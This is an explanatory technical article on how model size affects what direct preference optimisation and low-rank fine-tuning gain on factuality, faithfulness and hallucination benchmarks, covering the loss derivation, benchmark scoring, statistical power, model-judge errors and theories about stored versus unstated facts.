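# How model size affects what preference optimisation gains on factual and hallucination tasks

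## Preference optimisation, low-rank adaptation and kinds of hallucination

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. A person or another model has marked one answer in each pair as better, and the training makes that answer more likely relative to the other. Developers apply it after a model has learned from a very large body of text, to make its replies more helpful, safer or more accurate. Research on model size and factual errors centres on a variant called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

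A model's size usually means its number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A "1B" model has a billion of them. At the common precision of 16 bits per weight, a 1B model's weights take up about 2 gigabytes of memory, and a 70B model's take up about 140 gigabytes.

The same preference training on the same pairs could remove more factual errors from a 70B model than from a 1B model, or fewer. The larger model holds more facts, so the training may have more to bring out, but it also makes fewer errors to begin with, which leaves fewer to remove. The two models may also improve in different ways, since a model can stop giving a wrong answer either by giving the right one or by not answering.

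### SFT, RLHF and DPO

A model trained on raw text learns to continue it plausibly, which is not the same as answering a question well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem for OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a separate reward model learned to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the SFT model so that its answers earned high scores from the reward model. Training a model against a reward learned from human rankings is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

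The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3B-parameter model trained in this way to those of the original 175B-parameter GPT-3, although people can prefer an answer that is factually wrong.

RLHF needs a penalty as well as a reward, because a model trained on the reward alone drifts into text that the reward model can't score reliably. The penalty discourages the model in training, called the policy model, from moving away from a frozen copy of its starting point, called the reference model. RLHF also requires training several models and sampling new answers throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They tested the method on models of up to 6B parameters.

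Their derivation starts from a known fact about the RLHF objective. For a reward $r(x,y)$ on answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can be turned round to express the reward through the policy:

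$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Rafailov and colleagues then used the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy model and the reference model:

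$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta m)\big], \qquad m = \log \frac{p_w}{q_w} - \log \frac{p_l}{q_l}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). The policy model, with weights $\theta$, gives them probabilities $p_w = \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $p_l = \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, and the reference model gives them $q_w$ and $q_l$. $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

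The difference $m$ measures how far the policy has pulled the two answers apart compared with the reference model. The gradient of the loss, which training follows downhill, is then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log p_w - \nabla_\theta \log p_l\big)\Big]$$

The part in round brackets raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ weights the pair. It equals one half when $m$ is zero, shrinks towards zero as the model learns to separate the answers, and rises towards one if the model has shifted towards the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

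For example, suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the preferred answer is "Canberra" and the rejected one is "Sydney". The reference model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.2 and "Sydney" 0.4, and $\beta$ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Stage | Canberra | Sydney | $m$ | Weight of the pair | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Midway | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
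| Late | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.48 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the last row, the probability of Canberra has tripled and that of Sydney has fallen to a quarter of its original value, so $m = \log 3 + \log 4 = \log 12$, and the weight is $1/(1+12)$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the same shift in probabilities would lower the weight only to 0.44, and the pair would continue to affect the model's training for much longer.

The starting weight is one half regardless of the probabilities the reference model assigns. If the reference model had given Canberra 0.9 and Sydney 0.01, the first row would still show 0.50, because $m$ measures movement away from the reference, not whether the model is right. DPO therefore starts by giving pairs the model already orders correctly the same weight as pairs it orders incorrectly, and a larger model will usually order more pairs correctly.

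The loss also has no term for whether a response is true. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the same question about Australia, where an annotator may well prefer a fluent, confident sentence that names Sydney to the bare word "Canberra". If the labels in the table were swapped, the same arithmetic would teach the model the wrong capital.

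"The same preference training" can mean two different things. Standard DPO uses general preference pairs, which carry no labels for factual correctness, while factuality-labelled DPO orders or weights the pairs by which answer is correct. When Chaduvula and colleagues ran standard DPO on seven open models of 1B to 14B parameters, the rate of hallucinated answers, as judged by another model, rose in five of them.

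### LoRA and QLoRA

Memory is a practical obstacle to fine-tuning a 70B model. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so the computer must store each weight along with its gradient and the optimiser's running statistics. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts the requirement for a 65B model at more than 780 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than any single card has.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, avoids most of that cost. It freezes the model's weight matrices and learns a small correction to each of the chosen ones. For a frozen matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted matrix is

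$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the correction. The rank $r$ is small, often in single or double digits. Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has 16.8 million weights. At rank 8 the two added matrices have 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. The product $BA$ can still change every entry of the big matrix, but only in patterns that 8 directions can express. How the adapter's share of all the weights changes with model size matters when one compares sizes, and the comparisons of low-rank and full fine-tuning bear on it.

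Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the correction is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. This suits DPO well because the reference model is the starting model, whose weights stay frozen during training. Switching the adapter off recovers the reference model, so the user need not hold a second full copy in memory. After training, the user can add $BA$ to $W_0$, and the merged model runs as fast as the original.

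On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With rank-4 adapters on only two kinds of matrix, the file saved for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights. It stores each one in 4 bits instead of 16, converts them back to 16-bit numbers when a calculation needs them, and passes the gradients through them to the adapter, which stays at 16 bits. Dettmers and colleagues used this to bring the 65B model under 48 gigabytes, small enough to fit on one professional graphics card. For a 7B model, they measured about 5 gigabytes for the compressed weights and 26 megabytes for a typical adapter. They also put adapters on every linear layer, whereas Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention layers, so two studies that both report "LoRA" may have trained different parts of a model.

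LoRA appeals to users of small open models partly because it reduces memory use enough to train a 7B model on a consumer graphics card, and partly because preference datasets are small. Chaduvula and colleagues, for example, used 45,000 pairs. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data*, Szep, Rueckert and colleagues (2024) surveyed the comparisons and concluded that methods like LoRA often match or beat full fine-tuning below 100,000 examples, and that full fine-tuning is ahead only at around a million. LoRA can also need less computation. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of its training library, cites work by Thinking Machines Lab in which well-configured LoRA matched full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute.

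Adapters also make it practical to repeat one experiment across many model sizes. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) used low-rank fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B parameters, a range that few researchers could cover by updating all the weights. However, the results of such experiments are, strictly, evidence about adapters.

### Factuality, faithfulness, truthfulness and abstention

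Researchers use "hallucination" for several kinds of failure. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to content that conflicts with a source or cannot be verified against factual knowledge. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower use, limited to output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text in its prompt. The same answer can count as a hallucination under one definition but not the other, so it is safer to name the failures separately.

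**Factuality** is agreement with facts about the world. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data stop in September 2023. If a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games and the model names Tokyo, the answer is a factual error. It is not a hallucination under the narrow definition, however, because it agrees with the model's training data.

**Faithfulness** is agreement with a source text in the prompt. In another of their examples, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and the user asks where the games took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true but unfaithful because it contradicts the document. A more ordinary case is a summary that adds details missing from the original. On tasks of this kind, Ouyang and colleagues found invented information in 21% of the answers from their RLHF-trained models, compared with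 41% for GPT-3.

**Truthfulness**, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) test it in *TruthfulQA*, means not repeating common false beliefs. For example, GPT-3 told them that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis. This error comes from the training data itself, not from a gap in it. The claim is common on the web, and a model that has learned web text well will reproduce it. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. In 2021 the largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. The benchmark's creators have since reported, in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, that recent models no longer follow this pattern.

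**Abstention** is declining to answer or saying that one does not know. If a user asks about a bookstore that does not exist, "I don't know of it" is the best reply. Abstention is not an error, but it changes every count of errors. Bang and colleagues point out that it prevents hallucinated content without adding to the model's knowledge.

### What the benchmarks ask of a model

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite a popular misconception. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) sets out the three ways researchers score it. In MC1, only one of the listed answers is true, and the model's choice is whichever answer it gives the highest probability. MC2 lists several true and several false answers, and the score is the share of the total probability that falls on the true ones. In the generation version, the model writes an answer of a sentence or two, which a human or a specially trained model judges.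 "I don't know" counts as truthful in this version, so Lin and colleagues also score whether an answer is informative. The multiple-choice versions don't let the model abstain. They also compare the probabilities of ready-made answers, which is close to what DPO adjusts, and a better score doesn't necessarily mean that the model writes better answers of its own.

PopQA, from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), is a set of 14,000 short questions about people, places and works that vary widely in fame. Models answer without a source text, and an answer is right if it contains an accepted name. Larger models did better mainly on well-known subjects. On the 4,000 most obscure questions, a 6B model got about 15% right and a far larger GPT-3 model got 19%.

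*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each. It grades every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The third grade matters because models can differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Of two small commercial models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini tried nearly every question and got 8.6% right and 90.5% wrong, while Claude 3 Haiku declined three quarters of them and got 5.1% right and 19.6% wrong. Haiku looks more than four times as reliable if only wrong answers are counted, but it also answered fewer questions correctly.

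In HaluEval, a model reads an answer, dialogue reply or summary that it did not write and must say whether the text contains a hallucination. This tests recognition, so a model could improve at it without making fewer errors in its own writing.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) evaluates long-form answers by splitting a model's short biographies into single facts and computing the percentage that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58% in the original paper. The score ignores refusals and omissions, so a model can raise it by writing less.

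### Three possible answers

The gain from preference training may grow with model size. Chaduvula and colleagues think this is true of their own factuality-labelled method because larger models hold more knowledge for the training to elicit. If they are right, the 70B model should gain more from preference training even though it has fewer errors left to remove.

The gain may instead shrink as models get larger. *TrueBrief* (2026) reports diminishing returns in larger Qwen2.5 models after preference training for faithful summaries. Summarising doesn't require stored facts, because the source is in the prompt, and a small model that often misstates the source has plenty of room to improve.

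The kind of improvement may also change with model size. A 1B model that never learned an obscure date cannot get it from a few thousand preference pairs on other subjects, but it can learn to decline to answer. A 70B model may have the date stored and need only a little training to produce it. Both models would then give fewer wrong answers, perhaps by the same number of points, but only the larger one would give more right answers. Distinguishing these outcomes requires a benchmark that counts correct, incorrect and declined answers separately at each size, rather than one that reports a single hallucination rate.

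## Measuring a gain when larger models start with fewer errors

Any comparison of gains across model sizes depends on each model's starting error, its error rate before the preference training under study. In most recent measurements, starting error falls as models grow. How fast it falls depends on the questions, and on one well-known test in 2021 it rose with model size.

### Error rates by size before preference training

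That test was TruthfulQA, on which Lin and colleagues judged written answers from GPT-3 at four sizes. The share of true answers fell from 37% at 350M parameters to 20% at 175B. In GPT-Neo/J, a separate family, it fell from 44% at 125M to 27% at 6B. Much of the small models' lead came from vague or irrelevant replies that score as true. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose with size, from 10% to 18% in GPT-Neo/J and from 14% to 18% in GPT-3. Larger models did better in every family when the researchers changed a few words in each question so that it no longer prompted a misconception.

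Recent models show the opposite trend on TruthfulQA itself. Canale tested Qwen2.5 models trained only on raw text, using a version of the benchmark with two options per question. False answers fell from 53% at 0.5B parameters, no better than the 50% expected from guessing, to 12% at 72B.

Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, averaged each model's scores over a group of factuality tasks and a group of faithfulness tasks. Between 7B and 13B, Llama 2 gained 4.4 points on factuality and 1.8 on faithfulness. Bloom gained 5.6 and 4.1 points, respectively, between 560M and 7.1B. Factuality improved more than faithfulness with size in every family they compared except the chat versions of Llama 2.

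Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives newer scores for four sizes of one open model family. FACTS Grounding tests whether a long answer stays within the information in a supplied document.

| Gemma 3 | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, % correct | 2.2 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| FACTS Grounding, % | 36.4 | 70.1 | 75.8 | 74.9 |
| Training text, trillions of tokens | 2 | 4 | 12 | 14 |

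Here faithfulness jumps between 1B and 4B and then levels off, while recall of facts keeps rising from a very low base. These are finished chat models, already trained with reinforcement learning, so their scores are the starting point for any further preference training. The larger models were also trained on more text, so size is not the only difference between them.

Two larger surveys show why the slope varies so much from test to test. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models of 1B to 405B parameters for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked the results against publication databases. Among the Llama models, 42% of references went unverified at 8B, 18% at 70B and 13% at 405B. Reference quality followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of model size and of the amount published on the topic. At the bottom of the curve, models fill in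 a template with common surnames. Quality then climbs steadily before flattening at the top.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models on questions in seven tiers of obscurity. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the overall share of correct answers by about 16 points. The gain was 30 points in the fourth tier, but only 7 in the easiest and 2 in the hardest. Release date made almost no difference at a given size, so a new small model does not start with more stored facts than an old one of the same size.

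Larger models also make a different mix of errors. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares models of 8B to 32B with larger commercial ones. Failures to recognise the subject of a question fell from 55% to 12%, while errors of detail fell by only about 25%. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports a similar split for programming requests. Hallucination fell from 84% in models of up to 7B to 32% in models of at least 80B when the task was theoretically impossible, but only from 88% to 61% when the request named something plausible that does not exist, such as a software package.

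The trend can disappear over a narrow range of sizes. In the same programming tests, the two sizes of OpenAI's open gpt-oss model tied at 46%. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) reports hallucination rates that fluctuated across Phi-3 models from 3.8B to 13B. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) reports rates that fell unevenly across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 3B. Researchers therefore need to measure the starting error at each size rather than infer it from the parameter count.

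### Ways to state the gain

Suppose preference training lowers a small model's error rate from 40% to 30% and a large model's from 10% to 6%. These figures are invented. If $e_0$ is the error rate before training and $e_1$ the rate after it, the main measures are

$$\text{absolute gain} = e_0 - e_1, \qquad \text{relative error reduction} = \frac{e_0 - e_1}{e_0}$$

$$\text{change in log-odds} = \log\frac{e_0}{1-e_0} - \log\frac{e_1}{1-e_1}$$

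| Measure | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain | 10 points | 4 points |
| Relative error reduction | 25% | 40% |
| Relative rise in correct answers | 17% | 4% |
| Change in log-odds | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The absolute gain is the number of wrong answers avoided per hundred questions, which is what a user notices. The relative error reduction is the share of the original errors that training removed. Which model gains more proportionally depends on whether one counts errors or correct answers. The small model went from 60 to 70 correct answers per hundred, and the large model from 90 to 94. The large model lost a bigger share of its errors, but the small model had the bigger percentage increase in correct answers.

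The change in log-odds has the same magnitude whether one counts errors or correct answers. It also suits the S-shaped curve that Smith and colleagues fitted, on which a shift of a given size moves the score a lot in the middle and little at either end. Suppose training lowers the log-odds of an error by 0.44 in every model. If a small model starts with an error rate of 40% and a large one with 10%, their rates fall by 10 and 3.3 points respectively, so the small model appears to gain more. On SimpleQA, however, Gemma 3 fails to give the correct answer 97.8% of the time at 1B and 90% at 27B. The same change in log-odds would lower those rates by 1.2 and 4.7 points, so the large model would appear to gain more. Measured in points, the same effect can therefore seem to shrink or grow with model size, depending on how hard the questions are.

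Log-odds are harder to interpret than percentage points, and they vary widely when a model makes only a few errors. They also need adjusting on multiple-choice tests, where random guessing gets some answers right.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of measure. Developers usually apply SFT before DPO, so a researcher can report the gain over the SFT model, which isolates what preference training added, or the gain over the untrained model, which covers the whole procedure. Suppose the 40% and 10% error rates were measured after SFT, and the rates before SFT were 45% for the small model and 8% for the large one. Measured from the untrained models, the relative error reduction is 33% for the small model and 25% for the large one, the reverse of the order in the table. Fine-tuning can raise or lower factuality. Hong and colleagues found that Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2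 7B, scored 11.3 points higher than the original, while the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B scored 4.7 points lower than its base.

Another approach is to measure how much training a model needs to reach a fixed target. Canale counts the training examples needed before a model's rate of false answers drops to 10% and stays there at the next check, with its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, within 2 points of its starting value. In the invented example, the large model already meets the target and needs no training. A fixed target favours whichever model starts closer to it, and the advantage of the larger Qwen2.5 models shrank considerably when Canale instead required each model to halve its own starting error.

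### What a test of 500 questions can detect

An error rate $e$ measured on $n$ independent questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}$$

With 500 questions, the standard error of the measured error rate is 2.2 percentage points when the rate is 40% and 1.3 points when it is 10%. The 95% margin of error is about twice as large, at 4.3 and 2.6 points.

A gain is the difference between two measured rates, so it includes the uncertainty in both. If the researcher uses fresh questions after training, the small model's gain is 10 points with a margin of 5.9, and the large model's is 4 points with a margin of 3.4. Both models have probably improved. But the difference between their gains is 6 points with a margin of 6.8, so the researcher cannot conclude that the small model gained more.

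Using the same questions before and after training reduces the margin of error, because the difficulty of each question largely cancels out. The margin then depends on how many answers changed. Suppose training corrects 75 of the small model's answers and spoils 25, and corrects 30 of the large model's and spoils 10. If the changes in one model are unrelated to those in the other, the margin on the 6-point difference falls to 4.5 points, so the test can detect the difference.

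Even then, 500 questions are too few to reliably distinguish a relative error reduction of 25% from one of 40%. The large model's 40% reduction rests on only 50 errors before training and 30 after. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 2,400 questions, nearly three times as many as TruthfulQA contains. Many claims that larger models gain proportionally more will therefore be weaker than they look, unless several tests agree.

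Repeating the training with new random seeds does not remove this source of error, since every run is tested on the same questions. The number of test items can also overstate the number of distinct questions. Canale's 2,000 items on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, came from only 55 distinct questions. When Canale resampled the questions, the uncertainty grew for every behaviour tested, though none of the study's classifications changed.

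### Weaknesses of TruthfulQA

Some false size trends come from the test itself, and more questions of the same kind would not remove them. Lin and colleagues wrote 437 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions by testing drafts on the largest GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently answered correctly. This selection puts that model at a disadvantage by design. On the 380 unfiltered questions, its average truth score was still 9 points below that of the smallest GPT-3, compared with 12 points below on the full set. Filtering therefore explains part of the 2021 trend, but not most of it. GPT-Neo/J, which was not used for filtering, also became less truthful with size.

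The false options in MC1's multiple-choice questions often repeat the same misconception in different words, so a model can beat chance by picking the odd one out, without knowing the fact. A newer official version of the benchmark has two options per question, which prevents this. If larger models spot the odd answer more easily, or learn to do so from fewer preference pairs, their scores on the older version will improve faster without a matching gain in truthfulness.

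The answer format can also change which of two model sizes scores higher. Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *KG-FPQ*, found this with questions that contain a false premise, such as where in Liverpool John Lennon died (he died in New York). They used only facts that the model had already confirmed in a plain yes-or-no question. On one set about art, the 14B version of Qwen1.5 beat the 7B version by 81% to 74% when the answer was yes or no, but lost by 39% to 50% when it had to write a reply. Llama 2's 13B model beat its 7B model in both formats.

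Contamination is another risk. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so its questions and answers may be in newer models' training data. A larger model can memorise more of that data, which would lower its starting error and leave fewer errors for preference training to remove. The absolute gain would then shrink with model size for reasons unrelated to preference training. Google DeepMind warns that filtering test material out of the training data does not eliminate this risk, and Canale did not check Qwen2.5 for contamination.

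### Errors made by model judges

Free-text answers avoid the multiple-choice shortcut, but researchers have to grade them, usually with another model. Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to grade answers to TruthfulQA. Its agreement with human graders ranged from 83% on the smallest GPT-Neo model to 96% on the largest GPT-3, so its reliability varied with the model it graded. In UnifiedQA, a family of models built for question answering, the share of true answers fell by 4 points between 60M and 2.8B parameters according to human graders, but using the model judge's grades, it was 7 points.

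Length and style also affect judges' scores. Lin and colleagues' automatic graders did poorly on answers of several sentences, often marked carefully qualified statements as false, and were strongly biased towards rating longer answers as informative. Preference training can change how long and how cautious a model's answers are. If it lengthens a 1B model's answers more than a 70B model's, part of the accuracy difference measured with such a judge will be due to style.

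Even unbiased grading mistakes distort the comparison. The judge that Zhu and colleagues trained was right on 93% of human-labelled answers. Suppose a judge reverses the verdict on a random 7% of answers in the invented example. The small model's measured error then falls from 41.4% to 32.8%, and the large model's from 15.6% to 12.2%. These are relative reductions of 21% and 22%, so the large model's proportional advantage almost disappears. Wrong entries in the answer key have the same effect. An outside reviewer disagreed with 7% of a sample of TruthfulQA's reference answers, although Lin and colleagues suspect that the reviewer was mistaken in some of these cases.

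The judge's accuracy can vary with model size and answer style, which can create a false trend. To correct for this, researchers can have people grade a sample of answers at every model size, before and after training. A single overall accuracy figure for the judge is not enough, because it can hide this variation.

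## What theory predicts about model size and factual gains

Some theoretical arguments imply that preference training should correct more errors in larger models, and others imply the opposite. Both kinds can be partly right because they concern different errors. A model may fail to state a fact it has stored, or it may never have stored the fact, and training affects these two failures differently.

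### Stored facts that a model fails to state

The argument that larger models should gain more starts with how many facts they can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this by training models from scratch on invented biographies. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, so a model could learn these facts only by memorising them. They then calculated the minimum number of bits each model must have stored to reach its accuracy. A birth date with 67,200 possible values takes about 16 bits, and a whole biography takes about 47, excluding the name. After enough training, models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 1B model could store roughly 43 million such biographies, and a 70B model could store 70 times as many.

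Models trained on ordinary text will store much less than 2 bits per parameter. Reaching that figure required about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, and with 100 exposures it fell to 1 bit. Adding seven parts of junk text to each part of useful text cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. Compressing the trained weights to 4 bits left 0.7 bits per parameter. QLoRA may cause a similar loss because it also holds the frozen model in 4-bit form, but it uses a different compression method, and a model storing fewer facts than it could may lose less. The 2-bit figure is also uncertain, as Li cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits.

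A tenfold increase in parameters gives a model ten times the storage but raises its score by only 16 points. Li attributes this to the uneven frequency of facts on the web, where a few appear very often and most appear rarely. A larger model has already stored the common facts, so its extra capacity goes to rarer ones that few tests cover.

A model that stores more facts also doesn't necessarily leave more for preference training to bring out, because that depends on how many stored facts the model fails to state. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the preceding text of the article, and as directly recalled if the model could also answer four questions about it without that text. Two of the questions reversed the direction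 of the fact, asking for example which band Bobby Paterson helped to form instead of which bassist helped to form Love and Money.

| Share of facts, % | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly recalled | 0.9 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 36.2 | 61.6 |
| Stored but not directly recalled | 13.5 | 32.5 | 40.2 | 40.2 | 33.7 |
| Not stored | 85.7 | 57.1 | 36.2 | 23.6 | 4.8 |
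| Stored facts as a share of all failures | 14 | 36 | 53 | 63 | 88 |

The pool of unstated facts triples between 1B and 12B and then stops growing. It is smaller in GPT-5, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. The argument for larger gains is therefore plausible for small open models and weaker at the top of the range. But unstated facts make up a growing share of failures across the whole range. If training got every model to state the same fraction of these facts, correct answers would rise most in mid-sized models, while the relative reduction in errors would keep growing with size.

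The fraction may differ with model size. When Calderon and colleagues asked the Gemma models to reason step by step before answering, the 1B model recovered 4% of its unstated facts and the 27B model recovered 21%. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to reason this way, recovered 64%. The results suggest that a small model's stored facts are also harder to reach, though they come from reasoning rather than preference training.

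If the same training added as many correct answers at 1B as at 12B on facts like these, that would be evidence against the argument. The argument also implies that large models will improve mostly on obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from Wikipedia's least-visited pages but directly recalled only 63% of those, compared with 85% of the stored facts from the most-visited pages. An equal gain on famous and obscure subjects would suggest that training had improved something other than recall.

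### Fewer errors to remove and fewer useful labels

One reason to expect smaller gains from larger models is that they start with fewer errors to correct. This limits their absolute gain, but not the share of their errors they can remove. If a large model started with fewer errors than a small one and still had a bigger absolute gain on the same questions, that would show that this limit did not determine which model gained more.

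A fixed set of preference pairs could also reduce the relative gain. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pairs and gets 7% wrong at random. Before training, a small model ranks the false answer above the true one in 400 pairs, and a large model does so in 100.

| Invented example | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs whose label corrects the model | 372 | 93 |
| Pairs whose label would mislead the model | 42 | 63 |

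The small model gets about nine useful corrections for each misleading one, and the large model gets 1.5. In general, if the model misorders a share $e$ of pairs and the judge mislabels a share $\varepsilon$, the useful share is $e(1-\varepsilon)$ and the misleading share is $(1-e)\varepsilon$. These are equal when $e=\varepsilon$, so a model that is already as accurate as the judge gains nothing, on balance, from the judge's labels. Real judges probably make most of their mistakes on hard questions, which are also the ones a large model still gets wrong, so the large model's true ratio may be lower. General scaling studies of preference training examine the related case of a fixed reward model.

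This limit comes from the labels, not the large model. Researchers could test this by retraining both models on labels corrected by experts. If the large model's gain rose no more than the small model's, label errors would not explain the difference between their gains.

Calderon and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B had stored 63% of the facts it failed to recall directly, so most of these failures could potentially be corrected without adding new knowledge. This suggests that a large model's remaining recall errors aren't necessarily the hardest to correct, even though it already gets the easy questions right.

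### Training on facts the model does not know

The same pairs can contain facts that are familiar to a 70B model but unfamiliar to a 1B model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied the effect of unfamiliar facts in SFT in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first questioned PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google model, many times on each fact. Its most probable answer was always right for 24% of the facts and sometimes right for another 23%. For 17%, the right answer appeared only when they sampled less probable answers. The right answer never appeared for the remaining 36%, which they classed as unknown.

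They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different proportions of unknown facts and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown examples did almost no harm if training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on a development set peaked. They did a lot of harm after 50 passes, by which point the model had learned the whole set. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at the early stopping point and 25.8% at the end. On the test facts it had known best before fine-tuning, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8% between the same two points.

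A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

$K$ and $U$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. Suppose a small model and a large one learn all of the same training set, of which 55% is unknown to the small model and 15% to the large one. If the formula held for both, the small model would lose 1.3 points and the large one would gain 5.0. This is an extrapolation, because Gekhman and colleagues fitted the formula to a single model.

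Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model cannot use its existing knowledge to fit unfamiliar examples, so it learns a "blind guess" that suits them on average. It then falls back on this guess whenever a question is unfamiliar. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on four-option multiple-choice questions. The correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, but those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new questions, the less familiar the subject was, the closer the model came to choosing B half the time and C the other half.

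The same thing happened when they trained two reward models, one on answers by GPT-3.5 and the other on answers by Llama 2 7B, the model they were training. The first learned to give high scores to claims that Llama could not check, so it overrated unfamiliar claims. After reinforcement learning with the first reward model, 53% of the claims in Llama's biographies were true, compared with 64% with the second. For summaries of films and books, the figures were 54% and 80%. Preference pairs written by a much stronger model may carry the same risk, and more of their content will be unfamiliar to a 1B model than to a 70B model.

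The effect could be weaker under DPO than under SFT, because DPO's gradient raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, so whatever the two share largely cancels. If both answers name a specific city, the pair does little to teach the model to name cities at random. But if the preferred answer is long and detailed and the rejected one is cautious, the detail doesn't cancel, and the pair directly rewards unsupported detail. Gekhman and colleagues left DPO to future work, and Kang and colleagues used a different algorithm for their reinforcement learning.

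*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) refines the finding by separating types of knowledge that earlier experiments mixed in training. It also criticises those experiments for mostly using one kind of task, and cites Sun and colleagues, who found that newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. Gekhman and colleagues themselves found that replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know" stopped the decline from long training.

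None of these experiments compared model sizes, so the claim that small models are harmed more is still an inference. A direct test would sort the pairs by familiarity separately for a small and a large model, then train each on the same proportion of unfamiliar facts. If training still harmed the small model more, unfamiliarity would not be the reason.

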